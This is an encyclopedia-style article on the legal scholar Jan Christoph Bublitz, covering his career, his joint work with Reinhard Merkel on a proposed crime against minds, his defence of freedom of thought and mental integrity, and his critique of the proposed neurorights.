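# Jan Christoph Bublitz: career and work on freedom of thought

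## Career at the University of Hamburg and the legal ideas he works with

Jan Christoph Bublitz, who also publishes as Christoph Bublitz, is a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg. He works on criminal law, human rights and legal philosophy, and most of his writing concerns the legal protection of the human mind. He is a prominent advocate of freedom of thought, a human right that has been in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights since 1948 but that courts have seldom applied. He argues for reviving it largely because of neurotechnology, devices that measure or alter activity in the brain and nervous system. He opposes the campaign for new "neurorights" to govern these devices because he thinks existing rights are sufficient.

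In March 2026 Bublitz spoke at a public hearing of the German Ethics Council, which advises the German parliament and government. The transcript is *Neue Neurotechnologien* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2026). He told the council that the law has very different rules for bodies and minds, and gives minds little protection of their own. Neurotechnology exposes this gap because a slight physical effect on the brain can have a large mental effect. Introducing Bublitz, the session's chair, Hans-Georg Dederer, said it was fair to say that no lawyer in Germany or abroad had a higher profile in this area. Bublitz entered the field early.

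### Education and first publications

Little is public about Bublitz's education. LMU Munich's *Jan Christoph Bublitz*, an undated profile from a project he worked on, lists a PhD and an LLB, the bachelor's degree in law. The biographies from LMU, Hamburg and the Ethics Council do not name the university where he took the LLB, and they list no degree in philosophy. However, the brochure for the March hearing, also published as the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Neue Neurotechnologien* (2026), lists a past job at Oxford's philosophy faculty, without dates.

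Bublitz's first papers, published in 2003 and 2004 with a co-author named Gehrmann, were two studies of economic crime. One covered fraud in land sales by the Treuhandanstalt, the agency that privatised East German state property after reunification. The other covered how to calculate the loss when someone fails to press a financial claim. The publication list on the University of Hamburg's *Dr. Jan Christoph Bublitz* page shows no further work until 2009, by which time he had turned to questions about the mind. That year he and the Hamburg criminal lawyer Reinhard Merkel published an article on the autonomy and authenticity of personality traits that people have changed by enhancement. Both also signed *Das optimierte Gehirn* ("The optimised brain"), a memorandum by seven authors. In 2010 Bublitz asked whether candidates in the state law examination should face doping controls.

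His doctoral thesis develops a human right to mental self-determination, according to his profile from the Brocher Foundation, a Swiss foundation that hosted him for a research stay. This right, which he also calls cognitive liberty, is people's right to control their own minds, both by changing them and by refusing changes that others want to make. The published biographies don't give the thesis's exact title, date or supervisor. The title of a 2011 article, which moves from the criminal offence of bodily injury to a fundamental right to mental self-determination, gives some idea of how he came to the subject. In another article that year, he discussed the compulsory psychiatric treatment of offenders in secure hospitals, and with it what he called the freedom of dangerous thoughts.

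Hamburg's law faculty gave the thesis its prize for the best dissertation. In 2013 the IVR, an international association for the philosophy of law and society, also gave Bublitz its Young Scholar Prize.

Merkel, an early co-author of Bublitz's, studied law, philosophy and literature in Heidelberg and Munich, held professorships in Bielefeld and Rostock, and took the Hamburg chair in criminal law and legal philosophy in April 2000. He has been a member of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, and of the Ethics Council, and the faculty now lists him as an emeritus on the University of Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Jochen Bung* page. During a fellowship in Greifswald in 2013 and 2014, he worked on a book about free will, brain imaging and brain enhancement. In the last chapter he planned to establish a right to mental self-determination. In his report on that year, *Interventionen ins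 Ich und das Recht auf mentale Selbstbestimmung*, he called the right new. In a 2014 article, Bublitz instead called for a "renaissance" of freedom of thought, a right he described as forgotten. Their best-known joint paper, *Crimes Against Minds*, dates from the same year.

### Posts at Hamburg

Bublitz's posts are hard to put in order because most of his profiles are undated. The Brocher Foundation's profile lists him as a researcher and junior lecturer in criminal law and legal philosophy. It is probably the oldest, since it describes his thesis but doesn't mention the prizes or later projects. Around 2018 he was standing in for a junior professor of criminal law. That date is inferred from the faculty page listing the post, which gives several of his chapters as forthcoming in 2018.

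The University of Hamburg faculty's German page, *Dr. Jan Christoph Bublitz*, instead lists him as a research associate with the criminologist Peter Wetzels. Its publication list ends at the same point, but that is weak evidence for dating the job, because someone may have updated his position without updating the list.

The evidence for his affiliation is firmer from 2025, when *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) listed him at Hamburg's Centre for Law in the Digital Transformation. The law faculty runs the centre, and the University of Hamburg's *Centre for Law in the Digital Transformation (ZeRdiT)* page says it studies how law should regulate digital technology and how the technology changes law itself. The Ethics Council's brochure of March 2026 called Bublitz "Dr." and a legal scholar at the university, but gave no chair or rank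 for him, although it gave them for the professors on the programme. He was still at Hamburg in July 2026, when he gave a keynote at an online summit, which the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Freedom of thought in the age of neurotechnology* (2026) summarises. He is therefore a researcher at Hamburg, very probably still at the centre, and nothing published points to a permanent professorship.

### Research projects and editing

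Much of Bublitz's research has come out of externally funded projects in which he handles the law and others contribute medicine, psychology or engineering. The earliest project on his faculty page studied how behavioural methods can modify the traces of emotional memories. Its title asked whether there is "a duty to remember, a right to forget". Bublitz led the part on law and ethics. The partners included psychiatrists at the Charité hospital in Berlin, memory researchers at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands and neuroscientists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The Volkswagen Foundation funded the project. Modifying memories can create a legal conflict, because a victim may want relief from what happened while a court may need the victim as a witness.

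A second project, INTERFACES, examined the ethical, legal and social aspects of brain-computer interfaces that restore the ability to act and communicate. These devices pass signals between a brain and a computer. The federal research ministry funded the project, and Bublitz again led the legal part. One of its questions, basic to criminal law, was what counts as an act. Criminal law punishes acts, usually understood as willed movements of the body, but a paralysed person who moves a robotic arm by thought alone has moved no part of the body. Bublitz and three colleagues addressed this problem in a 2018 paper, *Doing things with thoughts*.

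Hybrid Minds followed, a project on neuroprostheses that rely partly on artificial intelligence. Neuroprostheses are devices that replace or support a function of the nervous system. In the University of Ottawa's *Professor Chandler coordinates international consortium investigating AI-based neuroprostheses*, the partners say that joining AI with human minds brings a new level of complexity, unpredictability and psychological impact. They wanted a single ethical and legal approach to such devices, informed by their users and engineers. The University of Ottawa (2020) announced a grant of 815,000 euros over three years, which Canadian, German and Swiss funding bodies shared through a European research network. That network's project page, ERA-NET NEURON's *HYBRIDMIND*, gives 2021 to 2024 as the planned dates and lists four project leaders: the Ottawa law professor Jennifer Chandler, who coordinated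 it, the ethicist Marcello Ienca, the Charité physician Surjo Soekadar, and Bublitz. Ienca is a leading proponent of neurorights, so Bublitz has spent years in a consortium with one of his main opponents. At the March 2026 hearing, Ienca said that he, Bublitz and two other colleagues had tried to carry out the first systematic study of its kind, with more than a hundred patients.

Bublitz has two further projects, one on psychedelics and one on virtual reality. The MIND Foundation, a psychedelics research charity, lists him as principal investigator of a project on the legal and ethical side of psychedelics' return to medicine. In a summer 2025 interview, the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, he credited advocates of cognitive liberty with helping to open the way for today's medical research, and thought it an open question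 whether the liberty reaches beyond medicine. On his Bluesky account, Bublitz (2025) announced an article arguing that countries which allow assisted suicide should offer candidates psychedelics, with support, to help them change their minds. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, lists the virtual reality project in its December 2024 speaker profile, *Christoph Bublitz*. The short profiles name neither partners nor funders for these two projects.

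Bublitz co-founded the Palgrave book series on law, neuroscience and human behaviour with the American law professors Marc Blitz and Jane Moriarty, and he is an associate editor of the journal *Neuroethics*. He also co-founded and co-directs the Freedom of Thought Research Network. With Blitz he edited two volumes of *The Law and Ethics of Freedom of Thought*, the second published in 2026. The Brocher Foundation reported that he would work on a book of his own on the subject during his stay there, and some time after 2022 the MIND Foundation reported that he was writing one. The Ethics Council's biography of March 2026 mentions only edited books.

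A smaller part of his work concerns how people make moral and legal judgments. In 2020 he and the philosopher Norbert Paulo edited a German reader on empirical ethics. He has since written on experimental jurisprudence, which uses psychological methods to study how people understand legal concepts such as intention or consent. In his paper on the subject, he uses German criminal law to examine what such findings can contribute to doctrinal reasoning, in which lawyers interpret and order existing rules. He also contributed to the Cambridge handbook on the field.

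### What human rights bind states to do

Under international law, states must respect, protect and fulfil human rights. Lawyers usually divide states' duties in this way, and Bublitz and colleagues use the same division. Respecting a right means not violating it, so the police may not forcibly access a suspect's thoughts. Protecting a right means stopping others from violating it.

The second duty is especially important in Bublitz's field because the likeliest intruders are companies. In the 2025 interview he described a video game that monitors the player's brain activity and secretly tests reactions to, for example, red cars. The company could discover desires the player had never fully understood and use them for advertising. Human rights law does not bind the company directly, but it obliges the government to protect the player. Fulfilling a right requires positive steps, and here Bublitz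 focuses on access to medical neurotechnology, which he considers a human rights issue in itself. He points out that the UN disability convention requires states to promote assistive technology.

A state may restrict most human rights if a law allows it, if the restriction serves a legitimate aim and if it goes no further than that aim requires. For example, Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, which still allows a house search under a proper warrant. No benefit to others can justify interfering with an absolute right. The right not to be tortured is the standard example, and freedom of thought is generally thought to be another.

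Article 18 of the Universal Declaration begins by stating that "Everyone has the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Article 18 of the covenant uses nearly the same words. Its third paragraph lets states limit the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief, where the limit is set by law and is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. The covenant has no such clause for thought itself. Lawyers infer from this that the inner sphere of thought, conscience and belief, which they call the *forum internum*, may not be limited at all. For example, the state may do nothing about a person's belief that a law is wicked, but it may act if the person commits arson in protest.

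The scope of the inner sphere is less settled. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *The future of freedom of thought* (2026) summarises a keynote in which the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre distinguished three protections: people may keep their thoughts private, nobody may manipulate those thoughts, and nobody may punish people for having them. Article 18 does not define "thought" or "manipulation". Because nothing can outweigh an absolute right, the argument is about what the right covers. A broad definition would outlaw advertising and perhaps schooling, while a very narrow one would protect only what nobody can threaten anyway.

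Courts have offered little guidance on the right to freedom of thought. Merkel attributes this neglect to an old assumption, which he finds in a 1942 US Supreme Court opinion, that even the "most tyrannical government is powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". On that assumption, thoughts needed no legal protection. Bublitz told the Ethics Council that people in 1948 were already worried about the influence of mass society and mass media on the individual, but that the right was then forgotten.

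Bublitz's German example is a 2011 decision of the Federal Court of Justice. The police had bugged a suspect's car and recorded him talking to himself. The court refused to admit the recording, reasoning that thoughts are absolutely protected and that this protection must cover thinking aloud in private. The German constitution does not expressly mention freedom of thought, so Bublitz treats the case only as indirect recognition of that freedom, and he calls the recognition fragile.

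Mental integrity is the right to have one's mind protected against harmful or unwanted interference. It is a newer right than freedom of thought and is more plainly worded. Article 5(1) of the American Convention on Human Rights, adopted in 1969, gives every person the right to respect for "physical, mental, and moral integrity". Article 3(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, protects "physical and mental integrity". Bublitz and colleagues write that the European provision was created with emerging technologies in mind and that its scope still needs to be defined. Mental integrity can cover interferences too weak to count as an attack on thought itself, and Bublitz places most of what neurotechnology can do today in that category. He concedes that it is not yet established law that the right also covers interferences that do not damage health, but he believes the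 provisions could be read that way.

To see how the rights differ, suppose a company sells a headset that records brain signals and can also stimulate the brain. Privacy covers the recordings and whatever the company infers from them about the wearer. If the stimulation leaves the wearer restless or unable to concentrate, the right to mental integrity applies, and if the wearer falls ill, so does the separate right to health. Freedom of thought applies only if someone uses the headset to extract or rewrite what the wearer is thinking, and the state can then no longer justify the interference by citing a competing interest such as solving a crime.

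In his July 2026 keynote, Bublitz gave two reasons for an absolute ban on interfering with other people's thoughts. Democracy needs citizens who form their own judgments, and thinking is central to a flourishing human life. Both reasons also support people who want to alter their own minds, by medicine, meditation or a drug, but an article against interference by others does not obviously help them. The right to mental self-determination in his thesis covers both protection from interference and the freedom to alter one's own mind. No treaty contains this right by name, so he has to derive it.

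## The work with Reinhard Merkel on crimes against minds

Bublitz developed much of the case for a right to mental self-determination with Reinhard Merkel. In three of their joint papers, published between 2009 and 2014, they moved from discussing drugs that change a person's character to proposing a new crime.

### Enhanced traits and manipulated offenders

In *Autonomy and Authenticity of Enhanced Personality Traits*, Bublitz and Merkel (2009) concluded that enhancement poses no unique threat to autonomy and that authenticity is the wrong condition for autonomy. Critics of enhancement worry that if a shy man takes a drug that makes him outgoing, his new sociability is not authentic, meaning not truly his own. Bublitz and Merkel found the idea of authenticity vague but took the worry seriously because most current theories of autonomy depend on authenticity. On those theories, a drug that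 makes the man less authentic may also make him less autonomous. Bublitz and Merkel worked through six enhancement scenarios and compared what the theories imply with how criminal courts reason.

"Guilty Minds in Washed Brains?" (2013) concerns people whose minds someone else has changed. For example, a stranger might secretly alter a man's brain so that he wants to rob a bank, and the man then plans and commits the robbery with a clear head. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do, usually look for capacities such as understanding and self-control. The robber has both, yet many people would hesitate to blame him. But if he deserves an excuse because he did not choose his desires, other offenders could claim the same excuse, since nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. The subtitle on the University of Hamburg publication list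 links "compatibilist excuses" to "the premises of liberal legal orders". The reasoning of the 2009 paper points towards holding the robber responsible, because if autonomy does not require authenticity, the foreign origin of a desire is not in itself an excuse. The stranger may also be guilty of the robbery, which is a crime against the bank, but it is much less clear what crime he has committed against the robber.

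Also in 2013, Bublitz alone published a chapter on cognitive liberty, "My Mind is Mine!?". According to Bestgen, in *Neurolaw*, he treats this liberty as the starting point for regulating neurotechnology, because every other freedom depends on having a mind of one's own. He also argued that bioconservatives, who oppose enhancement, should embrace cognitive liberty because it includes a right to refuse enhancement. It would protect, for example, an employee whose boss wants the staff to take drugs for concentration.

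### What existing law leaves out

Bublitz and Merkel begin *Crimes Against Minds* (2014) by observing that cutting someone's hair or causing a few seconds of minor pain can be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. They blame an old dualism of mind and body for the fact that the law protects bodies and brains systematically but minds only piecemeal. Lawyers assumed that minds were beyond outside control and that mental states were too elusive for the law to handle. Neuroscience weakens both assumptions because it could provide tools for changing mental states and observable evidence of them.

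Criminal law covers some mental harm. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) explain in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* that psychiatric injury can count as "actual bodily harm" in England under a statute of 1861. But prosecutors' guidance excludes psychological injury that falls short of a recognisable psychiatric illness, and the prosecution needs medical experts to prove the illness. Someone whose preferences another person has secretly changed may not be ill. Bublitz and Merkel find the law especially weak in such cases, where one person manipulates how another makes decisions. However, Knauer (2013) observed in *Der Schutz der Psyche im Strafrecht*, a book on how criminal law protects the psyche, that legislators had been trying to improve this protection for some time and that scholars had scarcely noticed.

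Bublitz and Merkel consider it premature to treat every unwanted change of mind as a brain injury, which would close the gap without a new crime. Mental states do depend on brain states, but until science can describe mental disorders adequately in physical terms, a court could recognise the relevant brain changes only by their mental effects. In practice it would be protecting the mind while calling the harm a brain injury.

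They also doubt that suing for damages would be enough. Many countries compensate psychiatric injury only if there was "nervous shock" or some physical sign of harm, and Bublitz and Merkel found no country where mental manipulation seemed to be an issue in such claims. In much of Europe, damages only compensate for a loss and do not punish, so they would be a weak deterrent.

### The argument for mental self-determination

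Bublitz and Merkel propose a right to mental self-determination, which the new offence would protect. *The various faces of vulnerability*, a paper on offering brain interventions to offenders, shows how the right would work in prisons. The state could not alter a convicted offender's mind without valid consent.

One argument for the right starts from Maoist re-education, which tried to change people's beliefs and desires through long indoctrination and partly succeeded. Bublitz and Merkel imagine a government that could do the same quickly and painlessly with neurotechnology. They find it obvious that governments must not do this, and infer that people have a right against it. Douglas and Forsberg think this inference is too quick. Perhaps governments should keep out of people's minds simply because interfering would usually do more harm than good, which would explain the prohibition without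 appealing to a right.

Douglas and Forsberg give a better example in support of the same conclusion. A barista thinks a regular customer looks sad and secretly puts a mild antidepressant in his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In a second version, the customer is wheezing and she secretly gives him an asthma drug. She interferes with his body to about the same degree in both versions, yet giving him the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a different way. A separate duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain the difference. The example will not persuade anyone who sees no moral difference between the two cases.

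Bublitz and Merkel's other main argument appeals to consistency. Libertarians in the tradition of John Locke hold that people own their bodies. The mind is even more central to who someone is, so anyone who accepts ownership of the body has a compelling reason to accept ownership of the mind. Bublitz and Merkel admit that "ownership" sounds too much like property in things, but they don't think the argument depends on the word, and Douglas and Forsberg agree. If bodily integrity matters because it protects autonomy, the same reasoning covers the mind, since hypnotising people against their will takes away control of their lives as surely as many physical assaults do. This is the stronger argument, because nearly all legal systems already protect the body. Even so, Douglas and Forsberg say they are "not at all convinced" that such arguments ultimately justify a legal right.

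Bublitz and Merkel also take the right to be implicit in existing law, as *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* notes, though whether it would still count as a new human right is a separate dispute. They do not promise anyone complete control, since people can't concentrate whenever they like, remember everything they want to or change a belief by wishing it were different. In *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, Ligthart (2025) reports that Zohny and colleagues sensibly read "control" here as freedom from interference by others. But people constantly influence one another's minds, and a criminal statute has to specify the few influences that deserve punishment.

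### The elements of the offence

The proposed offence covers severe interventions into other people's minds. It is based on a duty not to interfere severely with someone's mental integrity by "undermining mental control or exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses". A prosecutor would therefore have to show an intervention, a severe effect on the victim's mind and one of those two methods. Consent would normally rule out the offence, because the right also protects people who want to change.

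Interventions may be direct or indirect. An indirect intervention reaches the victim through the senses and is then processed psychologically, even if the victim never consciously notices it. All conversation is indirect. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain by another route and works mainly through chemistry or physics.

The severity requirement excludes the ordinary irritations of living with other people. In later work on mental integrity, Bublitz has described the threshold as a substantive alteration of mental functioning, capacities or important mental states. He includes forced "improvements", so on his account someone made more attentive against their will could still have a complaint.

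Undermining another person's control means influencing them in a way they cannot notice, weigh or resist. Exploiting a weakness means taking advantage of an existing limit, for example by pressing someone who is too exhausted to refuse. Indirect influence can count as either, so the offence covers more than tampering with brains.

Bublitz and Merkel concede that these terms are vague, but argue that statutes have to be abstract because they apply to countless different cases, and that lawyers make them concrete as cases arise. This is a good answer for a human right but a weaker one for a crime, because people must be able to tell in advance what could send them to prison.

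Bublitz and Merkel give the example of a restaurant that spikes its drinks with a substance that increases appetite. They mention ghrelin, a hormone that makes people eat more, and add that food experts have accused some companies of using appetite stimulants. A guest finishes her drink, feels hungry and orders another course. The intervention is direct because the substance acts on her through her bloodstream. She agreed to the drink without knowing about the substance. It also undermines her control, because she takes the hunger for her own and has no reason to resist it. Severity is the doubtful element. A court might well find one extra dessert too trivial, and convict only if the restaurant did this to its regulars for months or to someone with an eating disorder.

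Current German law would struggle to cover the case under any offence, serious or minor. Bodily injury requires physical mistreatment or damage to health, and a few hours of appetite hardly amount to either. Coercion requires force or a threat. Fraud requires a financial loss, but the guest received the food she ordered at the price on the menu. Food regulations might forbid the additive, but they would apply to what was in the glass, not to the interference with her decision.

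The paper's other examples show different gaps in the law. If an online shop flashes subliminal images at its customers, no substance enters their bodies, so a charge of bodily injury seems very unlikely to succeed. A person who covertly changes a patient's brain activity through an implanted electrode may break the law on computer intrusion, but that law protects data and devices. The case for the new offence is clearest when this interference changes the patient's mood or preferences, because the effect is severe and the patient can do little to resist it.

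### Whether the means should matter

In *Why Means Matter*, a 2020 book chapter, Bublitz defends the distinction between direct and indirect interventions, mainly because people have more control over the effects of indirect ones. A voter who hears a political speech can question it, compare it with what she knows or walk out, but she can't do the same with a drug that someone has put in her water. He also objects that direct interventions misappropriate mechanisms of the brain, which does not depend entirely on how much control the victim loses.

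From this he derives a general rule that the law should prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and presume that indirect ones are permissible, above all when they are exercises of free speech. He calls this a normative dualism because it treats the two routes differently. He does not claim that mind and brain are separate things, or that talk is natural and drugs are not. His reason for leaving most indirect influence alone is practical. As Ligthart quotes him, the right has to be reasonable in "a highly cooperative, interactive, and communicative society", which could not function if people needed permission to affect each other's minds.

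The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the idea that the difference between direct and indirect influence matters in itself. According to his parity principle, changing a person's surroundings is ethically on a par with changing the brain, other things being equal. If a brain intervention is objectionable because it is harmful or deceptive, so is an advertisement that is equally harmful or deceptive. Levy also argues that indirect influences often bypass a person's psychological capacities too, and that they cause far more injustice, harm and inequality overall than direct ones. Jesper Ryberg, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, says that people can sometimes control indirect influences but quite often cannot.

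Bublitz replied to Levy in the 2020 chapter. He argues convincingly that the two routes differ in how much control they leave a person, and that this gives the law a reason to care which one somebody used. He claims only that direct interventions "regularly" bypass control, so a few counterexamples do not refute him. Subliminal images are a harder case, because viewers can no more resist them than they can resist a drug. The offence can cover them, since it includes indirect influence that undermines control, but then it depends mainly on loss of control, and the route is only a rough sign of that loss. Levy's point about total harm also still holds. Propaganda and advertising may do more damage than brain stimulators, even if free speech is a good reason to tolerate much of it.

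Thomas Douglas, who has also questioned whether influence through the senses is less objectionable, distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable influence differently. His 2026 book *Protecting Minds* defends a right against mental interference by appealing to intuitions about cases and to self-ownership, much as Bublitz and Merkel did. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'*, the right covers actions that significantly alter mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Ratoff reaches a similar position in *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, where he objects to all nonrational influence, including some advertising and nudging. Both would treat a secret drug and a subliminal image alike, which is simpler than Bublitz's presumption with exceptions. However, at least on Ratoff's version, a great deal of everyday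 persuasion becomes suspect. Bublitz's chapter predates Douglas's book and so does not respond to it.

Some legal writers hold views closer to Bublitz's. Mendlow (2018), an American criminal law theorist, argues that people have a right against the "direct and forcible manipulation of their minds", and uses it to explain why the state may not punish mere thoughts. But Ligthart warns against making directness a condition of the right to mental integrity, since European judges have already applied that right to defamation and threats of violence, which work entirely through words and images. He is criticizing a definition by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno that covers only direct and harmful manipulation. Bublitz's threshold of seriousness avoids this problem. Ligthart accepts, though, that directness may still matter when a court decides whether an interference was justified.

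Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel raise a more basic objection. They argue that a right to mental integrity is superfluous, because familiar rights already provide the protection, and too demanding, because people are generally free to influence each other. Aas has answered them by comparing mental integrity with other integrity rights, such as those over bodies, territory and data. Bublitz's presumption in favour of indirect influence addresses much of the worry that the right is too demanding. On whether the right is superfluous, Douglas and Forsberg describe a housemate who relieves a sleeping person's leg pain by holding magnets just above the scalp. The housemate has plainly done something wrong, but a right to bodily integrity fits the case badly because nobody has touched the sleeper.

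### Laws against mental manipulation

No legislature appears to have enacted the offence that Bublitz and Merkel proposed, and Bublitz has since suggested a separate one for probing minds. Older laws and drafts have similar aims, and most of them are directed at religious sects. Bublitz and Merkel cite a French provision against the fraudulent abuse of a person's ignorance or weakness. It covers, among others, people in a state of psychological subjection who are led into seriously harmful acts. In 2024 France also made it a crime to put someone into such a state, if this gravely damages their health or leads them to such an act. Neither provision would protect the restaurant guest. The paper also quotes a Swiss commission's 1999 draft against repeated, systematic attempts to impair a person's autonomous judgement, and a Swedish commission's proposal to punish "improper influence".

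Italy had a broader offence called *plagio*, which punished anyone who brought another person into total subjection. In 1968 a court convicted the writer Aldo Braibanti, a gay man, of *plagio* over his relationships with two young men. The Italian Constitutional Court struck the offence down in 1981 because it was too vague for anyone to say reliably what conduct it prohibited. An offence of "undermining mental control" would also have to make clear what conduct it prohibits.

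## Freedom of thought and the case against new neurorights

Bublitz's opposition to new neurorights depends on the existing right to freedom of thought. He called for its revival in the 2014 article "Freedom of Thought in the Age of Neuroscience". Discussion of Article 18 had mostly concerned religion and, to a lesser degree, conscience. Bublitz treated freedom of thought as a guarantee in its own right that should protect people's minds against unwanted interference, particularly by brain imaging and brain stimulation. Ligthart (2025) writes in *What is thought, or what should it be?* that Bublitz was one of the first to bring human rights into the debate about neurotechnology.

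In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (2022), Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues list much the same protections as Susie Alegre, against forced disclosure, punishment and manipulation of thoughts, but they rule out altering thoughts only when it is done "impermissibly". More tentatively, they add a duty to create conditions in which people can think freely, for example by preventing the media from becoming heavily one-sided.

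Much then depends on the meaning of "impermissibly". Bublitz has proposed a two-step test, which Nora Hertz summarises in *„Neurorechte“* (2023). A court would first ask whether the influence had harmed someone's thoughts or cognitive capacities beyond a certain threshold. It would then ask how far the influence had bypassed or undermined the person's control. The test resembles the definition of the crime he proposed with Merkel, but the threshold matters even more here because a state could never justify a breach of this right.

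Compulsory psychiatric treatment is a hard case for an absolute right to freedom of thought. A doctor who drugs a delusional patient against the patient's will is trying to change what the patient thinks. If that infringes an absolute right, no medical benefit can justify it. Hertz answers that the ban on torture is also absolute, yet some compulsory treatment does not infringe it. Treatment that aims to restore a patient's mental capacities might likewise fall outside the ban on interfering with thought.

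### What counts as a thought

Bublitz examines the definition of "thought" in "What is Thought?", a chapter in the second volume he edited with Marc Blitz. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words and may consult the drafting records if the result is obscure or absurd. Bublitz finds the ordinary meaning of "thought" vague. He defends what he calls the Robust view, that Article 18 covers a broad range of thoughts and the activity of thinking itself. In a reply in the same volume, Ligthart defends the Moderate view, that the right mainly covers thoughts with a major impact on how a person lives, such as political or philosophical convictions.

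Ligthart and Bublitz disagree about two kinds of evidence, one of which is the drafting history of the Universal Declaration. The drafters added "thought" to religion and conscience to protect political, scientific and philosophical views, and Ligthart takes this as a guide to the word's meaning. Bublitz answers that nobody meant the list to be exhaustive, that the drafters were short of time and that they kept referring to the "inner man", a broader idea. Ligthart largely concedes this point and accepts that the records may establish only a minimum of what the word covers.

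Bublitz concedes less about the European Court of Human Rights. The court has repeatedly said that freedom of thought, conscience and religion covers only views with a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Bublitz thinks this formula belongs to cases about outward conduct. People who act on a belief may be claiming an exemption from a general rule, as conscientious objectors to military service do, and such exemptions have to be narrow. An unexpressed thought generally affects nobody else, so that reason does not apply. Ligthart replies that the court is interpreting Article 9 of the European Convention, which lets people manifest a religion or belief but does not cover the expression of thoughts, which is protected by the separate right to freedom of expression. When the court applies its formula to "thought", it can therefore hardly mean anything but inner thought.

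Ligthart is more convincing about what the court's words mean, though he concedes that the court has never applied them to a case about inner thought. But those words do not bind interpreters of the UN covenant, and the UN Human Rights Committee has said that Article 18 of the covenant protects thought "on all matters". Bublitz's view is therefore stronger for the covenant, the subject of his chapter, than for the European Convention.

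Ligthart and Bublitz are closer in practice than the labels suggest. Bublitz agrees that the law, as applied today, restricts the right to important philosophical or similar beliefs, and both think an absolute right has to be narrow. Ligthart narrows it by the content of the thought, Bublitz by the seriousness of the interference. Suppose the police, investigating a poisoning, forcibly scan a suspect's brain to learn whether he prefers tea or coffee. For Ligthart, such a preference is usually too trivial for Article 18, so the suspect would have to rely on privacy or another right that the state may limit. Bublitz would accept it as a thought and ask how grave the interference was, weighing the intrusiveness of a forced scan in the suspect's favor and the triviality of the content against him.

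Bublitz's approach protects people better against extreme methods. Its weakness is that seriousness is a matter of degree, so judges who sympathised with the police could set the threshold high and bring back the weighing of interests that an absolute right is supposed to exclude.

### The campaign for neurorights

The Neurorights Initiative, founded at Columbia University, assumes that existing law leaves gaps. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) traces the initiative to a 2017 article in *Nature* by 25 researchers, coordinated by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering. The researchers wrote that the world was on a path to technology that could decode people's mental processes and directly manipulate the brain mechanisms behind their intentions, emotions and decisions. They called for new clauses in international treaties.

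The Initiative proposes five rights. A right to personal identity would stop technology from disrupting the sense of self. A right to free will would give people "ultimate control" over their decisions, without unknown manipulation by neurotechnology. A right to mental privacy would keep neural data private and their sale strictly regulated. The other two are rights to equal access to mental augmentation and to protection from algorithmic bias.

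Its biggest success was in Chile, which amended its constitution in October 2021. Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* quotes the amendment as protecting "the integrity and mental indemnity of the brain" and reports that Mexico and Brazil are pursuing similar reforms. Bublitz declined to say whether the amendment was right for Chile, because he did not know Chilean law well enough. But he pointed out that constitutional changes usually follow years of public and scholarly debate.

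### Bublitz's objections

Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, called for the lobbying to stop. He accepted that neurotechnology can violate human rights and will probably require changes in the law, but he objected to these five rights and to "neurorights" as a category.

He fears that human rights will be devalued if there are too many of them. They carry weight in political struggles partly because they are few, and if every important interest becomes a human right, governments can more easily treat all of them as rhetoric. He therefore applies a version of Occam's razor, under which anyone who wants a new human right must show that it is necessary. This puts the burden of proof on the Initiative, which may still be able to meet it. Bublitz himself recalls that Jeremy Bentham ridiculed the rights in the French declaration of 1789, and that this ridicule now looks misguided.

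He also found very little legal scholarship behind the proposal. He knew of no peer-reviewed work in human rights or constitutional law that clearly explained what any of the five rights meant, except for mental privacy. He argued that knowing the brain does not make someone an expert in regulating brain technology. Ienca also complained that academic work on neurorights was scarce, although he mentioned two publications that had developed the Initiative's proposal. Bublitz's objection is weaker now than when he made it, because Genser, Herrmann and Yuste published a report on the alleged gaps, *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*, in May 2022, three months after his article.

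New rights also restrict what elected majorities may decide. Strict rules on neural data could obstruct useful research, and strong mental privacy could keep evidence from criminal courts. Access to augmentation could change schools and the competition for jobs. Bublitz complains that the Initiative had not assessed such drawbacks. But the right he prefers, an absolute freedom of thought, restricts majorities more than any right with exceptions. In his 2025 interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, he said that nobody should alter or reveal people's thoughts without their consent, even if this makes police work harder.

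His most important objection is that the Initiative ignores existing law. The Initiative reasons that because nobody in 1948 could have imagined neurotechnology, the Universal Declaration has no provisions for it. Bublitz accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. Legislators write general rules so that they will cover cases nobody foresaw, and courts and treaty bodies have been developing human rights law since 1948. He finds it hard to see which actual case a court would decide differently under the five rights. This is a good reply, but it relies on courts to extend rights they have barely used. In the interview he conceded that suitable cases may take years to reach them, and he wants international bodies to issue guidance in the meantime.

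Bublitz also accuses the Initiative of "neuroexceptionalism", treating the brain as different in kind from everything else the law deals with. Internet searches, phone location records and bank data are sensitive too, so he sees no need for a separate framework for brain data. European data protection law already has a special category for sensitive data, including health and genetic data. If that category omits some brain data, legislators can add "neurodata" to it.

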